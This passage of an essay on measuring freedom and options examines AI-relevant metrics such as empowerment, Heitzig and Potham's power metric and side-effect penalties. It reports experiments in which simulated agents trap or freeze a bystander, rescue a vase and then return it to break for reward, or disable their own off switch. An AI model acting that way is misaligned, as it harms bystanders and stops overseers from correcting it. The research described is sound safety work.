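*Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* makes a related point about the abolition of slavery, which gave freedom to slaves but took some away from slave-owners, who were no longer free to beat people and force them to work. In Steiner's terms, control over the slaves' bodies passed from the owners to the slaves. Nearly everyone would agree that abolition achieved something, which suggests that a total of freedom, whether or not it can change, leaves out most of what people care about in such cases.

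There are also good reasons to doubt that the total is fixed. Control can disappear without passing to anyone. If somebody lays mines across a field and then dies, no living person can use the field. People can also gain control without taking it from anyone, as when engineers build the first bridge over a gorge. Steiner could reply that nobody had been preventing people from crossing, but the bridge adds options on the all-inclusive view that a civilization needs.

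Another difficulty is that a fixed number of things can produce very different numbers of options, depending on who controls them. Suppose two people share control of twelve on-off switches. If one person controls all twelve, they can produce 2¹² = 4,096 settings and the other person can produce only one, which makes 4,097 in total. If each controls six, they can produce 64 settings each, or 128 in total. The total is therefore far higher when one person controls everything, if we count combinations as Carter recommends. If we measure each person's options in bits, the total is 12 either way. Steiner's claim is true of the number of switches and bits, but not of the number of combinations.

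### Helping one person at another's expense

*Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom* quotes the familiar objection that maximizing total liberty would sacrifice some people's freedom whenever others gained more. The same thing can happen by accident if the maximizer considers only one person's options.

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this with simulated AI assistants in *When Empowerment Disempowers*. Other researchers had proposed that an assistant should increase a user's empowerment (the capacity of the channel from the user's actions to later states) instead of guessing what the user wants. Yang and colleagues put the assistant in a small grid with two simulated people, a user and a bystander. Both earned a reward for reaching a goal and could stand on the same goal square, so neither had to lose for the other to win. The assistant had no information about where the goals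 were, and learned by trial and error to increase one of four measures of the user's options: an estimate of empowerment, the number of places the user could reach, and two measures of how widely the user's final position could vary.

The experiment used four hand-designed grids. In the first, the assistant could push and pull boxes, and in the second it could only push them. In the third it had no body and could move any box. In the fourth it could also freeze the bystander for four steps. The bystander lost empowerment in every grid, whichever of the four measures the assistant was increasing.

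In the first grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box to a spot where it trapped the bystander in a hallway, although stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. In the fourth grid, the assistant used the freeze more often as training went on, although the bystander was not part of its objective.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the goals and the keys that people needed to collect first. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. The four exceptions all had a goal in the hallway. The harm also occurred when the two people had different goals, so it didn't come from a conflict over what they wanted.

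The obvious remedy is to have the assistant increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander earned more reward than before, but the user earned less.

Yang and colleagues explain that the effect requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can use at a time, and that they started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible. The figure of 106 out of 110 therefore doesn't estimate how often the effect would occur elsewhere. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a measure can ignore everyone's goals yet favour one person over another.

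Adding the two scores is also only a partial remedy, because an assistant that maximizes the sum will take three bits from the bystander whenever this gives the user four, even if those three bits are all the bystander has. Yang and colleagues say that whether the user should accept a loss for the bystander's sake depends on whose interests the assistant ought to serve.

### A metric that favours people with few options

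In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham proposed an objective for AI systems that takes account of how power is distributed. They revised the formula and derived most of it from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

It starts with a list of goals that a person might have. A goal is a set of possible states of the world, and the person has attained it when the world is in one of those states. The list must be broad enough that whatever happens, at least one goal is attained.

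For each person and each goal, C is the chance that the person would attain the goal if they wanted it. The calculation allows for human error and averages over what other people might want. It also discounts slightly for delay. If the discount factor is 0.99 per step, a goal the person is certain to reach in ten steps has C = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

An individual's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals on the person's list and ζ is a number greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining any of them has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. Raising C to a power rewards reliability. Two certain goals give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, but four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

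Because the formula allows for mistakes, extra options can reduce a person's power. Suppose people are 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. With five options, they get what they want 83% of the time and have 1.8 bits of power. Their power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options. With 100 options, they succeed only 17% of the time, and their power drops to 1.5 bits.

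The formula also gives different values for Cohen's room and the open room, even though it is applied to one person at a time. If the two goals are being inside and being outside, a person in the open room can be sure of achieving either and has 1 bit, ignoring delays. In Cohen's room, with a 20% chance of getting out, the same person has log₂(1 + 0.04) ≈ 0.06 bits.

The last step combines everyone's power at a given moment:

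P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the metric penalizes inequality. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1. Each person then contributes one divided by their effective number of options, so someone with 256 options contributes 1/256 and someone with no choice at all contributes 1. The sum measures powerlessness, and the minus sign turns it into a measure of power.

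For example, suppose one person in a pair has 256 options and the other has 1, while in a second pair each person has 8. For the unequal pair, P = −log₂ (1/256 + 1) ≈ −0.006. For the equal pair, P = −log₂ (1/8 + 1/8) = 2.

| Measure | 256 options and 1 | 8 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Total options | 257 | 16 |
| Joint outcomes, if the choices are independent | 256 | 64 |
| Total bits | 8 | 6 |
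| P with ξ = 1 | −0.006 | 2 |

Every measure except P ranks the unequal pair higher. Under P, the equal pair wins as long as ξ is above about 0.19, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact value of ξ.

The exact value of ξ matters more in closer cases. With ξ = 1 and long lists, Heitzig and Potham calculate that taking one option from a person requires giving at least two to someone equally powerful, or at least five to someone with twice as many options. If two people have two options each and one of them drops to a single option, losing their last real choice, no gain to the other can make up for it. Gains to two other people could, for example if both rose from two options to five. With ξ = 3, even unlimited gains to seven others would not be enough.

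The only experiment in the 2025 paper involved a simulated robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. That is encouraging, but an experiment with only one person couldn't test how the metric divides power between people.

### Which axioms are ethical choices

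Some of Heitzig and Potham's axioms mainly give the formula a tidy mathematical form. One requires small changes in power to have small effects on the score. Another makes a person's power add up across unrelated parts of their life, which explains the logarithm in I.

A further axiom requires that delaying everything by the same amount for everyone should not change how situations rank. Together with the requirement that a person whose power doesn't change shouldn't affect the ranking, this leaves three ways for a person's bits to count towards the total. Their contribution can grow exponentially with their bits (total options is one case), grow in proportion to them (total bits), or level off as they gain more (which leads to P). So these axioms are compatible with several rows of the table, including some that favour the unequal pair.

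A choice about fairness rules out total options and total bits. Heitzig and Potham offer two axioms, either of which is enough. Under the first, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one improves the total, provided that the weaker person doesn't overtake the stronger. Under the second, no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who starts out equally powerful. They accept that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights.

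That judgement isn't neutral, though many people would share it. Someone who thinks a civilization's greatest achievements depend on giving a few people exceptional freedom will reject both axioms. A libertarian might object to taking options from people who acquired them fairly. P conflicts with both of these views, even though it is value-free.

Treating every goal on a person's list alike is another ethical choice. A person who can be sure of achieving any one of three dismal goals has log₂ 3 bits, the same as someone with three wonderful ones, so Sen's objection to the plain count applies here too. The axiom that it makes no difference which person has which amount of power is less controversial, though it conflicts with the belief that parents or elected leaders should have more power than others.

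The metric also depends only on the power of individuals, as Schmidt recommends. This works well for the locked room but less well for choices that a whole civilization makes. Suppose 101 people vote on whether to replace the present system with a world federation, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. Someone who wants the federation has about a 54% chance of getting it. If a dictator decides instead, and is equally likely to want either system, everyone else has a 50% chance of getting the one they want. With about a million voters, the chance under democracy falls to 50.04%, and P differs between the two arrangements by less than a thousandth of a bit. A dictator would normally restrict people in many other ways, which P would reflect, but P hardly distinguishes majority rule from dictatorship when the only difference is who decides the civilization's future.

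In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention that P could instead include the collective power of every group of people. That would avoid having to select groups, but a simple version can give odd results. Exactly half of the groups that 101 people could form are majorities, and the same number include any given dictator, so democracy and dictatorship tie if we count only the groups that can guarantee the federation. Democracy scores higher if we use each group's chance of getting the federation instead, because 45 people who vote together will nearly always win if the other 56 split at random. Someone would still have to decide how to weight the groups, for example whether a million neighbours should count as much as a million people born on a Tuesday.

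### Why an extra person lowers the score

Adding anyone with finite power to a population lowers P, however many options the person has and however little they affect anyone else. P is minus the logarithm of a sum, and a person with I bits of power adds 2^(−ξI) to that sum. This term is greater than zero whenever I is finite, so each extra person makes the sum larger and P smaller.

This follows from one of the axioms, under which adding a person whose power grows without limit leaves P unchanged. Since P always rises with each person's power, adding anyone with limited power must lower P.

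If N people have I bits each and ξ = 1, the formula becomes

P = I − log₂ N.

Doubling the population therefore lowers P by one bit, and everyone would need twice as many options to make up for it. Eight billion people with about a million options each (20 bits) have a P of about −12.9. One person with no choice has a P of 0 and so ranks higher. In an empty world the sum is zero, and P rises without limit as the sum approaches zero.

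Few people would accept these rankings as measures of how much choice a civilization has. They make more sense if P measures powerlessness, since each new person can lack options they might have had. But someone who wants to keep humanity's future open can use P to compare a plan for a small population with a plan for a large one only if they agree that extra people make things worse.

A fixed list of people avoids some of this. If a person who dies stays on the list, their power doesn't fall below 0 bits, because at least one of their goals is always satisfied. Their death usually lowers P, as it should. The difficulty then arises with people who don't exist yet. Suppose a couple with 8 options each has a child who will also have 8. If the list includes only living people, the birth lowers P from 2 to about 1.42. If the child was already on the list with 0 bits, the birth raises P from about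 −0.32 to 1.42.

So if the list includes only actual people, it is better to have fewer people, and if it includes all possible people, it is better for as many of them as possible to be born. Whoever writes the list has to decide whether it is good to create additional people, which is one of the most disputed questions in ethics. Heitzig and Potham say that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large contexts, but the example of the couple shows that they can arise with only three people.

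The same structure appears in the formula for long-term power, which combines the values of P at successive moments. For a single, certain history it is

L = −log₂ Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP),

where t is the number of steps from now, γ is a discount factor below 1, and η is a positive number that penalizes unevenness over time. Every additional moment adds something positive to the sum and so lowers L. If γ = 0.99 and P never changes, a history that goes on forever scores about 6.6 bits less than one that stops after a single moment. A modeller can prevent this by letting extinction repeat as a permanent state in which everyone has 0 bits, but has to think of doing so.

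The discount factor favours the present generation. Under an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call impatience, power is better the sooner it comes. If each step is a year and γ = 0.99, events a hundred years from now have 37% of the weight of present events, and events five hundred years from now have 0.7%. An AI system with a limited planning horizon may need such a discount. But people who want to preserve options for later generations usually care about those generations for their own sake, and many of them would consider a weight of 0.7% a serious injustice.

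### Who and what goes on the lists

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their metric depends on the granularity of the system's model of the world and on the choice of possible goals. They warn that either could lead to convenient but inaccurate models and to "wishful thinking". They also expect that identifying who counts as human will be difficult, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

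Counting goals raises the familiar problem that the total depends on how finely the goals are divided. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham note that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and suggest treating every state of the world as its own goal, which would avoid the need for a separate list. The metric would then depend on how finely the model divides those states. They had rejected a similar idea in their 2025 paper, partly because lists of single states would not behave well when someone refined the model.

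When a metric compares people, how finely it divides their options also affects who seems disadvantaged. Suppose a pianist and a farmer can each spend a free afternoon in four ways. If someone splits each of the pianist's options in two, according to which composer the pianist plays, the pianist has 3 bits and the farmer still has 2. An AI system guided by P would now give priority to the farmer, although neither person's afternoon has changed. So the people whose lives the designers understand least, and describe most coarsely, could get the most help. If the designers instead listed trivial variations as separate options for people they knew little about, those people would seem to need less help than they do.

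Deciding who counts as human can matter even more, because P gives much weight to people with very little power. A newborn can attain almost nothing by its own choices, so it has roughly 0 bits and, with ξ = 1, adds about 1 to the sum. Raising the baby to 1 bit would lower the sum by 1/2, as much as giving unlimited power to 128 adults who already have 256 options each. An AI system that followed P would therefore act very differently depending on whether its designers had included babies, and people who disagree about the moral status of embryos would also disagree about whether to include them.

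## Checking whether many measures agree

If no single metric is neutral, perhaps people should trust only the rankings that many metrics share. If the same plan comes out ahead under rival lists, weights and values, its lead can't depend much on any one of them. But someone still has to decide which metrics or value systems must agree, and if they include a wide range, almost no rankings will be shared by all of them.

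### When every possible preference must agree

Suppose we accept a ranking only if it holds under every possible preference ordering, and each ordering judges a set by its best member. Then P offers at least as much as Q only if P contains everything in Q. The proof has two halves:

- If P contains everything in Q, then Q's best option is also in P, whichever ordering we use. P's best option is therefore at least as good, and every ordering agrees that P offers at least as much.
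- If Q contains an option x that P lacks, some ordering puts x above everything else. By that ordering Q is strictly better, so the orderings don't all agree that P offers at least as much.

Only set inclusion remains, and it can't compare plans A and B. The proof needs only six of the 720 orderings of the six futures, provided that each puts a different future first. Requiring just those six to agree already leaves unranked every pair of plans that inclusion can't rank.

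### Foster's effective-freedom ranking

Foster requires agreement only within a chosen family of orderings. P has at least as much "effective freedom" as Q if, by every ordering in the family, P's best option is at least as good as Q's. A family of one ordering gives the indirect-utility rule, and the family of all possible orderings gives set inclusion.

People can agree on which set of options is better even when they disagree about every option. Foster's example is Kamala, a Bollywood fan who sometimes wants dance scenes and sometimes wants fights. Her ranking of four films in one mood is the exact reverse of her ranking in the other. But in both moods, she prefers a choice between the best dance film and the best fight film to a choice between the two films ranked in the middle.

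Something similar happens with the two plans. Take the supporters of world government and of local independence from the earlier example, who value a set's best future as follows:

| Values | Best future under plan A | Best future under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| World government | 10 | 10 |
| Local independence | 3 | 10 |
| World government, but only from Nairobi | 10 | 4 |

If the family contains only the first two rows, plan B wins because it is as good as plan A for supporters of world government and better for supporters of local independence. We don't need to know how likely either outlook is or how strongly its supporters feel. As with Kreps's formula, extra copies of a federation make no difference.

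With these two outlooks, the ranking orders or ties 1,813 of the 1,953 pairs of option sets, about 93%, whereas inclusion ranks 31%. Adding the Nairobi supporters lowers the figure to 1,573 pairs, about 81%, and the ranking no longer compares plans A and B.

So plan B wins only if we leave out the Nairobi supporters. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, say the family might contain one person's different points of view, the preferences of everyone in that person's society, or every preference that a reasonable person could have. Each interpretation gives a reason to leave some orderings out. But a society's present members can't speak for people not yet born, and "reasonable" is as disputed here as it was for counting reasonable choices.

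The ranking also assumes that people learn their preferences before they choose. Kamala's middling films are worthless to her only because she knows her mood by the time she picks a film. If she had to book in advance, she might prefer a film that is tolerable in either mood. A civilization may well have to commit before it knows what is best, and would then have a reason to keep compromise futures open.

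In 2002, Sen proposed a stricter rule for such choices. A single option in P must be at least as good as every option in Q under every ordering in the family. Plan B passes even this test if we leave out the Nairobi supporters, because both remaining groups think the Geneva federation is at least as good as anything in plan A.

Foster also considers filling the gaps by counting. An option counts towards a set's score if, by every ordering, the set contains something at least as good. When the family includes all three outlooks, plan B scores 5 and plan A scores 4, because plan B has no adequate substitute for the Nairobi federation and plan A has none for the cities or the villages. But the score again depends on how finely the options are divided. Listing the Nairobi federation three times, with a different flag each time, puts plan A ahead 6 to 5.

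Puppe and Xu study another way of filling the gaps. They pool two sets and count how many options from each set at least one ordering would put first in the pool. The resulting ranking can be circular. Suppose a civilization might have a federation with a bill of rights, three federations without one, a network of cities, or scattered villages. Everyone prefers the federation with a bill of rights to the three without one, but tastes otherwise vary, so every future in a pool is somebody's favourite unless everyone prefers another future in that pool. The three federations without a bill of rights then beat the cities and villages by 3 to 2, the cities and villages beat the federation with a bill of rights by 2 to 1, and that federation beats the three without one by 1 to 0.

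### Taking a vote among metrics

Instead of asking whether value systems agree, we could ask whether option metrics do. The plain count alone gives four results for the two plans, depending on whether the capitals matter and whether a dictatorship belongs on the list:

| Metric | Plan A | Plan B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine count, with each capital listed separately | 4 | 3 | A |
| Coarse count, with one entry for a federation | 2 | 3 | B |
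| Fine count without the dictatorship | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Coarse count without the dictatorship | 1 | 3 | B |

The metrics don't all agree, so a rule that requires unanimity doesn't select a plan. If each metric counts as one vote, Plan B wins 2 to 1, with one tie.

Now suppose a supporter of plan A adds two more metrics, both fine counts, which give the dictatorship weights of 0.9 and 0.8. They score plan A at 3.9 and 3.8, against 3 for plan B, so plan A now wins the vote by 3 to 2. The civilization hasn't changed, and neither new metric is obviously less reasonable than the original.

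The new metrics closely resemble the fine count, but they aren't identical to it, since the fine count gives a lone dictatorship and a lone federation the same score and the new metrics don't. To exclude them as duplicates, somebody has to decide how different two metrics must be before they get separate votes. This is the problem of individuation again, applied to metrics instead of futures, and supporters of plan B can exploit it just as easily by adding variants of the coarse count.

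Requiring unanimity has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Adding a near-copy of a metric that already favours plan A doesn't change whether the metrics agree, but adding one metric that disagrees with the rest is enough to end the agreement. If we admitted counts based on every possible way of dividing futures, inclusion would again be the only ranking left, because dividing the futures differently can reverse any other ranking.

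The metrics on a short list can still agree surprisingly often. Suppose there are five options in a strict order of worth, and one set of options ranks at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on both its number of options and its best option. Foster reports that this rule leaves only about 10% of pairs of sets unranked. But the result depends on having settled the list of options. For someone who thinks the Geneva federation is best, the two plans tie on their best option, so their ranking depends on how options are counted. The fine count puts plan A ahead, and the coarse count puts plan B ahead.

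### How often rankings survive new weights

Economists have faced the same problem with composite indices, which combine several scores into one. The Human Development Index, for example, combines health, education and income. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank robustness of composite indices*, examined which of its country rankings would stay the same if the weights changed. They found that some hold whatever the weights are, while others change easily.

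If an index is a weighted average, one country stays ahead under all possible weights only if it is at least as good on every component. Otherwise, someone could put all the weight on a component where it is behind. How often this happens depends on how closely the components agree. Economists measure this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two components rank the same way minus the share that they rank in opposite ways. For three components without ties, the share of comparisons that survive every set of weights is

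(1 + τ₁₂ + τ₁₃ + τ₂₃) / 4,

where τ₁₂ is Kendall's tau for the first two components, and so on. To see why, give each component +1 if it puts the first country of a pair ahead and −1 if it puts the second ahead. If all three components agree, the three products of two signs are all +1, and the formula gives 1 for that pair. If one component disagrees, the products add up to −1, and it gives 0. Averaging over all pairs gives the share that survives.

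The three components agree on which country leads in 25% of comparisons if they are unrelated, 70% if each tau is 0.6, and 85% if each is 0.8. More components make full agreement rarer. With ten unrelated components, one country leads on all of them in only 1 comparison in 512.

But a high survival rate is not always reassuring. Components may agree because a country is doing better in several distinct ways, or because they measure much the same thing. *Composite Indices*, by Foster, McGillivray and Seth, examines the links among robust rankings, Kendall's tau and redundancy, using indices of human development, economic freedom and environmental performance. Option metrics can be redundant too. Ten versions of the fine count would agree on nearly everything, but their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

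Requiring agreement under all possible weights is also very demanding, so Foster, McGillivray and Seth use a method that accounts for how confident people are in their initial weights. They keep a share 1 − ε of the initial weights and let the remaining share ε be divided among the components in any proportions. The larger the ε at which a ranking still holds, the more robust it is.

Suppose someone gives 60% of the weight to the fine count of the two plans and 40% to the coarse count. Plan A then leads by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. Moving weight to the coarse count reduces this lead the most, and the lead disappears when ε reaches 1/6, since the two counts then have equal weight. If the fine count starts with 90%, plan A stays ahead until ε reaches about 0.44. This helps someone who already favours the fine count, but not two people who disagree about whether the capitals matter, because they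 won't start from the same weights.

Another check treats each set of weights as a voter, as Athanassoglou (2013) does in *Robust Multidimensional Welfare Comparisons*. For the table of four metrics, every way of dividing the weight among them gets one vote. A vote goes to plan A whenever the weight on the fine count exceeds the weight on the coarse count plus twice the weight on the coarse count without the dictatorship. That happens for about 17% of the voters, so plan B wins easily. But listing the fine count three times raises plan A's share to about 53%. So the result can still depend on how many near-copies of a metric are on the list, even though every possible weighting gets a vote.

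### Averaging instead of agreeing

The alternative is to average over value systems, as Kreps and Arrow did. Foster quotes Arrow's view that a useful concept of freedom "must lead to a complete ordering", which agreement rarely provides. Averaging always provides one because it gives every set a number, but it requires a probability for each value system and a common scale for the strength of their preferences. Checking for agreement requires neither.

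The two approaches are closely related. Foster shows that one set has at least as much effective freedom as another exactly when its average is at least as high under all possible probabilities. In the example with two outlooks, plan B never scores below plan A, whatever the probabilities. Once we include the Nairobi supporters, plan B leads only if supporters of local independence are at least about 86% as likely as Nairobi supporters. Someone who thinks supporters of local independence are twice as likely as Nairobi supporters can therefore rank the plans without knowing the exact probabilities.

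This seems the most practical use of the idea. People who agree on a range of probabilities can check whether a ranking holds across that range, without settling on exact figures or requiring the ranking to hold under every conceivable outlook. But they have to agree on the range, which will usually reflect their views about which outlooks are plausible.

### Averages that restrain AI agents

AI safety researchers have built averages like these into penalties that discourage AI agents from closing off options. The agents learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and they may do needless damage on the way. In a standard example, an agent rewarded for crossing a room breaks a vase because it stands on the shortest path. Designers can't list everything an agent shouldn't break, so they want a general measure of lost options.

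Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty compares the present state of the world with a default state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(default, s) − R(now, s), 0).

Here S is the set of all possible states and |S| is its size. R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can eventually get from x to s and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the fraction of all states that the agent could have reached from the default but can no longer reach.

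This is an average over goals, with one goal for each state and a weight of 1/|S| on each goal. The goal for state s gives a reward of 1 for reaching s and 0 for anything else. In a world without chance, the most reward an agent starting from x can get is R(x, s), and adding this up over all the states gives the number of states the agent can reach. So counting reachable states is equivalent to assuming these goals and weights. Kreps's formula reduced to the plain count under the same assumption, so this average also ranks plan A higher on the list of six futures and plan B higher on the list of four.

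Weighting all states equally can give odd results. Suppose an office contains a vase, which can stand in any of nine places or be broken, and a hospital's only copy of its patient records, which are either intact or erased. That makes 10 × 2 = 20 states. If the agent breaks the vase, 18 of the 20 states become unreachable, so the penalty is 0.9. If it erases the records, 10 become unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. If the designers had described the vase only as intact or broken, both penalties would be 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often care much more about some states than others, and suggest adding weights learned from human feedback.

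The penalty also depends on which plan is the default. On the list of six futures, replacing plan A with plan B removes three futures, for a penalty of 3/6, while replacing plan B with plan A removes two, for a penalty of 2/6. On the list of four, the penalties are 1/4 and 2/4 respectively. An agent that followed this rule would penalize losing plan A's options more on the list of six and losing plan B's options more on the list of four.

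Comparing states one by one can detect losses that comparing totals misses. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that destroys a dish of sushi and puts a vase in its place. The agent's empowerment might not change, because it can reach just as many states, but the penalty would include the loss of every state with the sushi.

Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents a more general method, attainable utility preservation. It replaces the single-minded goals with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can represent any goals. It penalizes an action according to how much it raises or lowers the agent's ability to achieve each of them. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will also stay able to pursue the right one, even though its designers haven't specified it. For example, if a factory robot has the wrong instructions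 but hasn't broken any expensive equipment, its designers can still correct it.

Turner reports that the method works even with randomly generated goals, which contain no information about what the designers want. This is probably the best evidence that a value-free penalty can be useful. But someone still has to choose the list of futures. Suppose each goal gives every future on the list an independent random value between 0 and 1. The expected value of the best of k futures is then k/(k + 1), so plan A scores 0.8 and plan B scores 0.75. If the list combines all the federations into one entry, plan A scores about 0.67 and plan B still scores 0.75. In both cases, averaging over random goals ranks the plans the same way as the plain count, so the ranking still depends on how finely the list divides the futures.

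### What the experiments tested

The original experiments used tiny simulated grid worlds in which Krakovna and colleagues knew what good behaviour would look like. In one, a box blocked the way to a goal, and the shortest path required the agent to push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. Agents with either penalty took the longer path and kept the box movable. An older penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the default state, failed because pushing the box either way made an exact return impossible, so both paths had the same penalty.

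Other worlds tested the choice of default. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person. When the default was the starting state, agents with either penalty took the sushi off the belt, because once the person ate it, every state in which it is uneaten would be ruled out. The agents left the sushi on the belt when the default was what would have happened without them.

But that default, in which the agent does nothing from the start, caused a problem in another world, where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Some agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have without them. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

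In another test, agents could disable their own off switch. When the default was a world where the agent did nothing, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while those penalized for any change in their options did not. Penalizing gains as well as losses seems safer here, but it can stop an agent from making improvements that people want.

Turner later tested attainable utility preservation in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complex patterns. The method reduced side effects there without making the agents worse at their tasks.

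These results show that averaging over many goals can prevent some kinds of damage when somebody has already described the world sensibly. They are less helpful for deciding whose options an agent should protect, because both penalties are based on the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that a sufficiently powerful agent could change the world drastically and still reach nearly every state it could reach before. People might not be able to reach those states. For example, an agent might demolish a village and remain able to rebuild it, while the villagers had no way to make it do so.

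Work from 2025 and 2026, such as Heitzig and Potham's human-power metric, has moved towards measuring people's options instead of the agent's. But this leaves open which person's options should count, as the bystander's losses in Yang and colleagues' experiments showed.

### Shah's argument

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that a measure of an agent's impact can't easily be objective, safe and useful at once. An objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one rules out every catastrophe, and a useful one still lets the agent do things people want.

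Any two of these are much easier to combine than all three. A penalty so large that the agent never does anything is objective and prevents it from causing a catastrophe by acting, but makes it useless. A tiny penalty is objective and lets the agent work, but isn't safe. If the designers know exactly what people value, they can make the agent safe and useful, but the measure is no longer objective.

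Shah's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. If people had cared enormously about remaining the best players, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that uses no information about human values must treat AlphaGo the same way whether or not people care that much. Allowing AlphaGo would make the measure unsafe for people who do, while forbidding it would make the measure less useful to us.

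One reply is that a machine can win at Go while leaving people free to switch it off and be the best players again. On this view, real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, and harmless actions don't. That is plausible for most goals, but some people want certain things never to happen even once. If someone wants nobody ever to create a being in extreme agony, a single case defeats that goal, even if the creator can stop afterwards.

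Another reply is that Shah hasn't proved the claim, and that researchers have already solved several seemingly hopeless problems with impact measures. Shah accepts that there is no proof. But if "objective" means neutral among all conceivable values, a short argument supports the claim. Every action is a catastrophe under some conceivable value system. A measure that is safe under every value system must therefore forbid every action, just as requiring every preference ordering to agree leaves only set inclusion. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, since an agent that stops steering a car on a motorway will crash it.

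The argument is much weaker if the measure only has to be neutral among values that people actually hold. Nearly everyone would rather not have toxic chemicals in a river. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of the plant's waste. The system might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Weighting the chemicals by how much harm they do would fix this, and those weights depend on values that few people dispute. Lindner and colleagues say that specifying such values in general is still an open problem.

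Krakovna largely agrees with Shah. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people want, but that it doesn't need to be independent. Designers can include human preferences in how they describe the world or in how they weight different options.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, had given an example of why they would need to. A butterfly flapping its wings may change all the weather on Earth a year later, and so may almost anything an agent does. People don't mind this, but they would mind if an agent deliberately sent a hurricane towards a city. Both actions change the weather, and part of the difference is that people care about the city.

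A separate penalty might still be useful even if designers have to learn what people value anyway and could just give the agent those values. Krakovna isn't certain, but told AXRP that a separate penalty might be easier for people to inspect and understand. Naiff and Goel add that people may agree more about what has a large impact than about what is good. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a momentous act, even though they would have disagreed about whether to do it.

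That is a good reason to expect impact measures to be less controversial than measures of value. Naiff and Goel also suggest handling the remaining disagreements cautiously, by treating an action as high-impact if it has a high impact on anybody. An agent that followed this rule would avoid many disasters. But the rule would give little help in choosing between plans A and B, because supporters of local independence would lose a great deal under plan A, as would people who want a federation governed from Nairobi under plan B.
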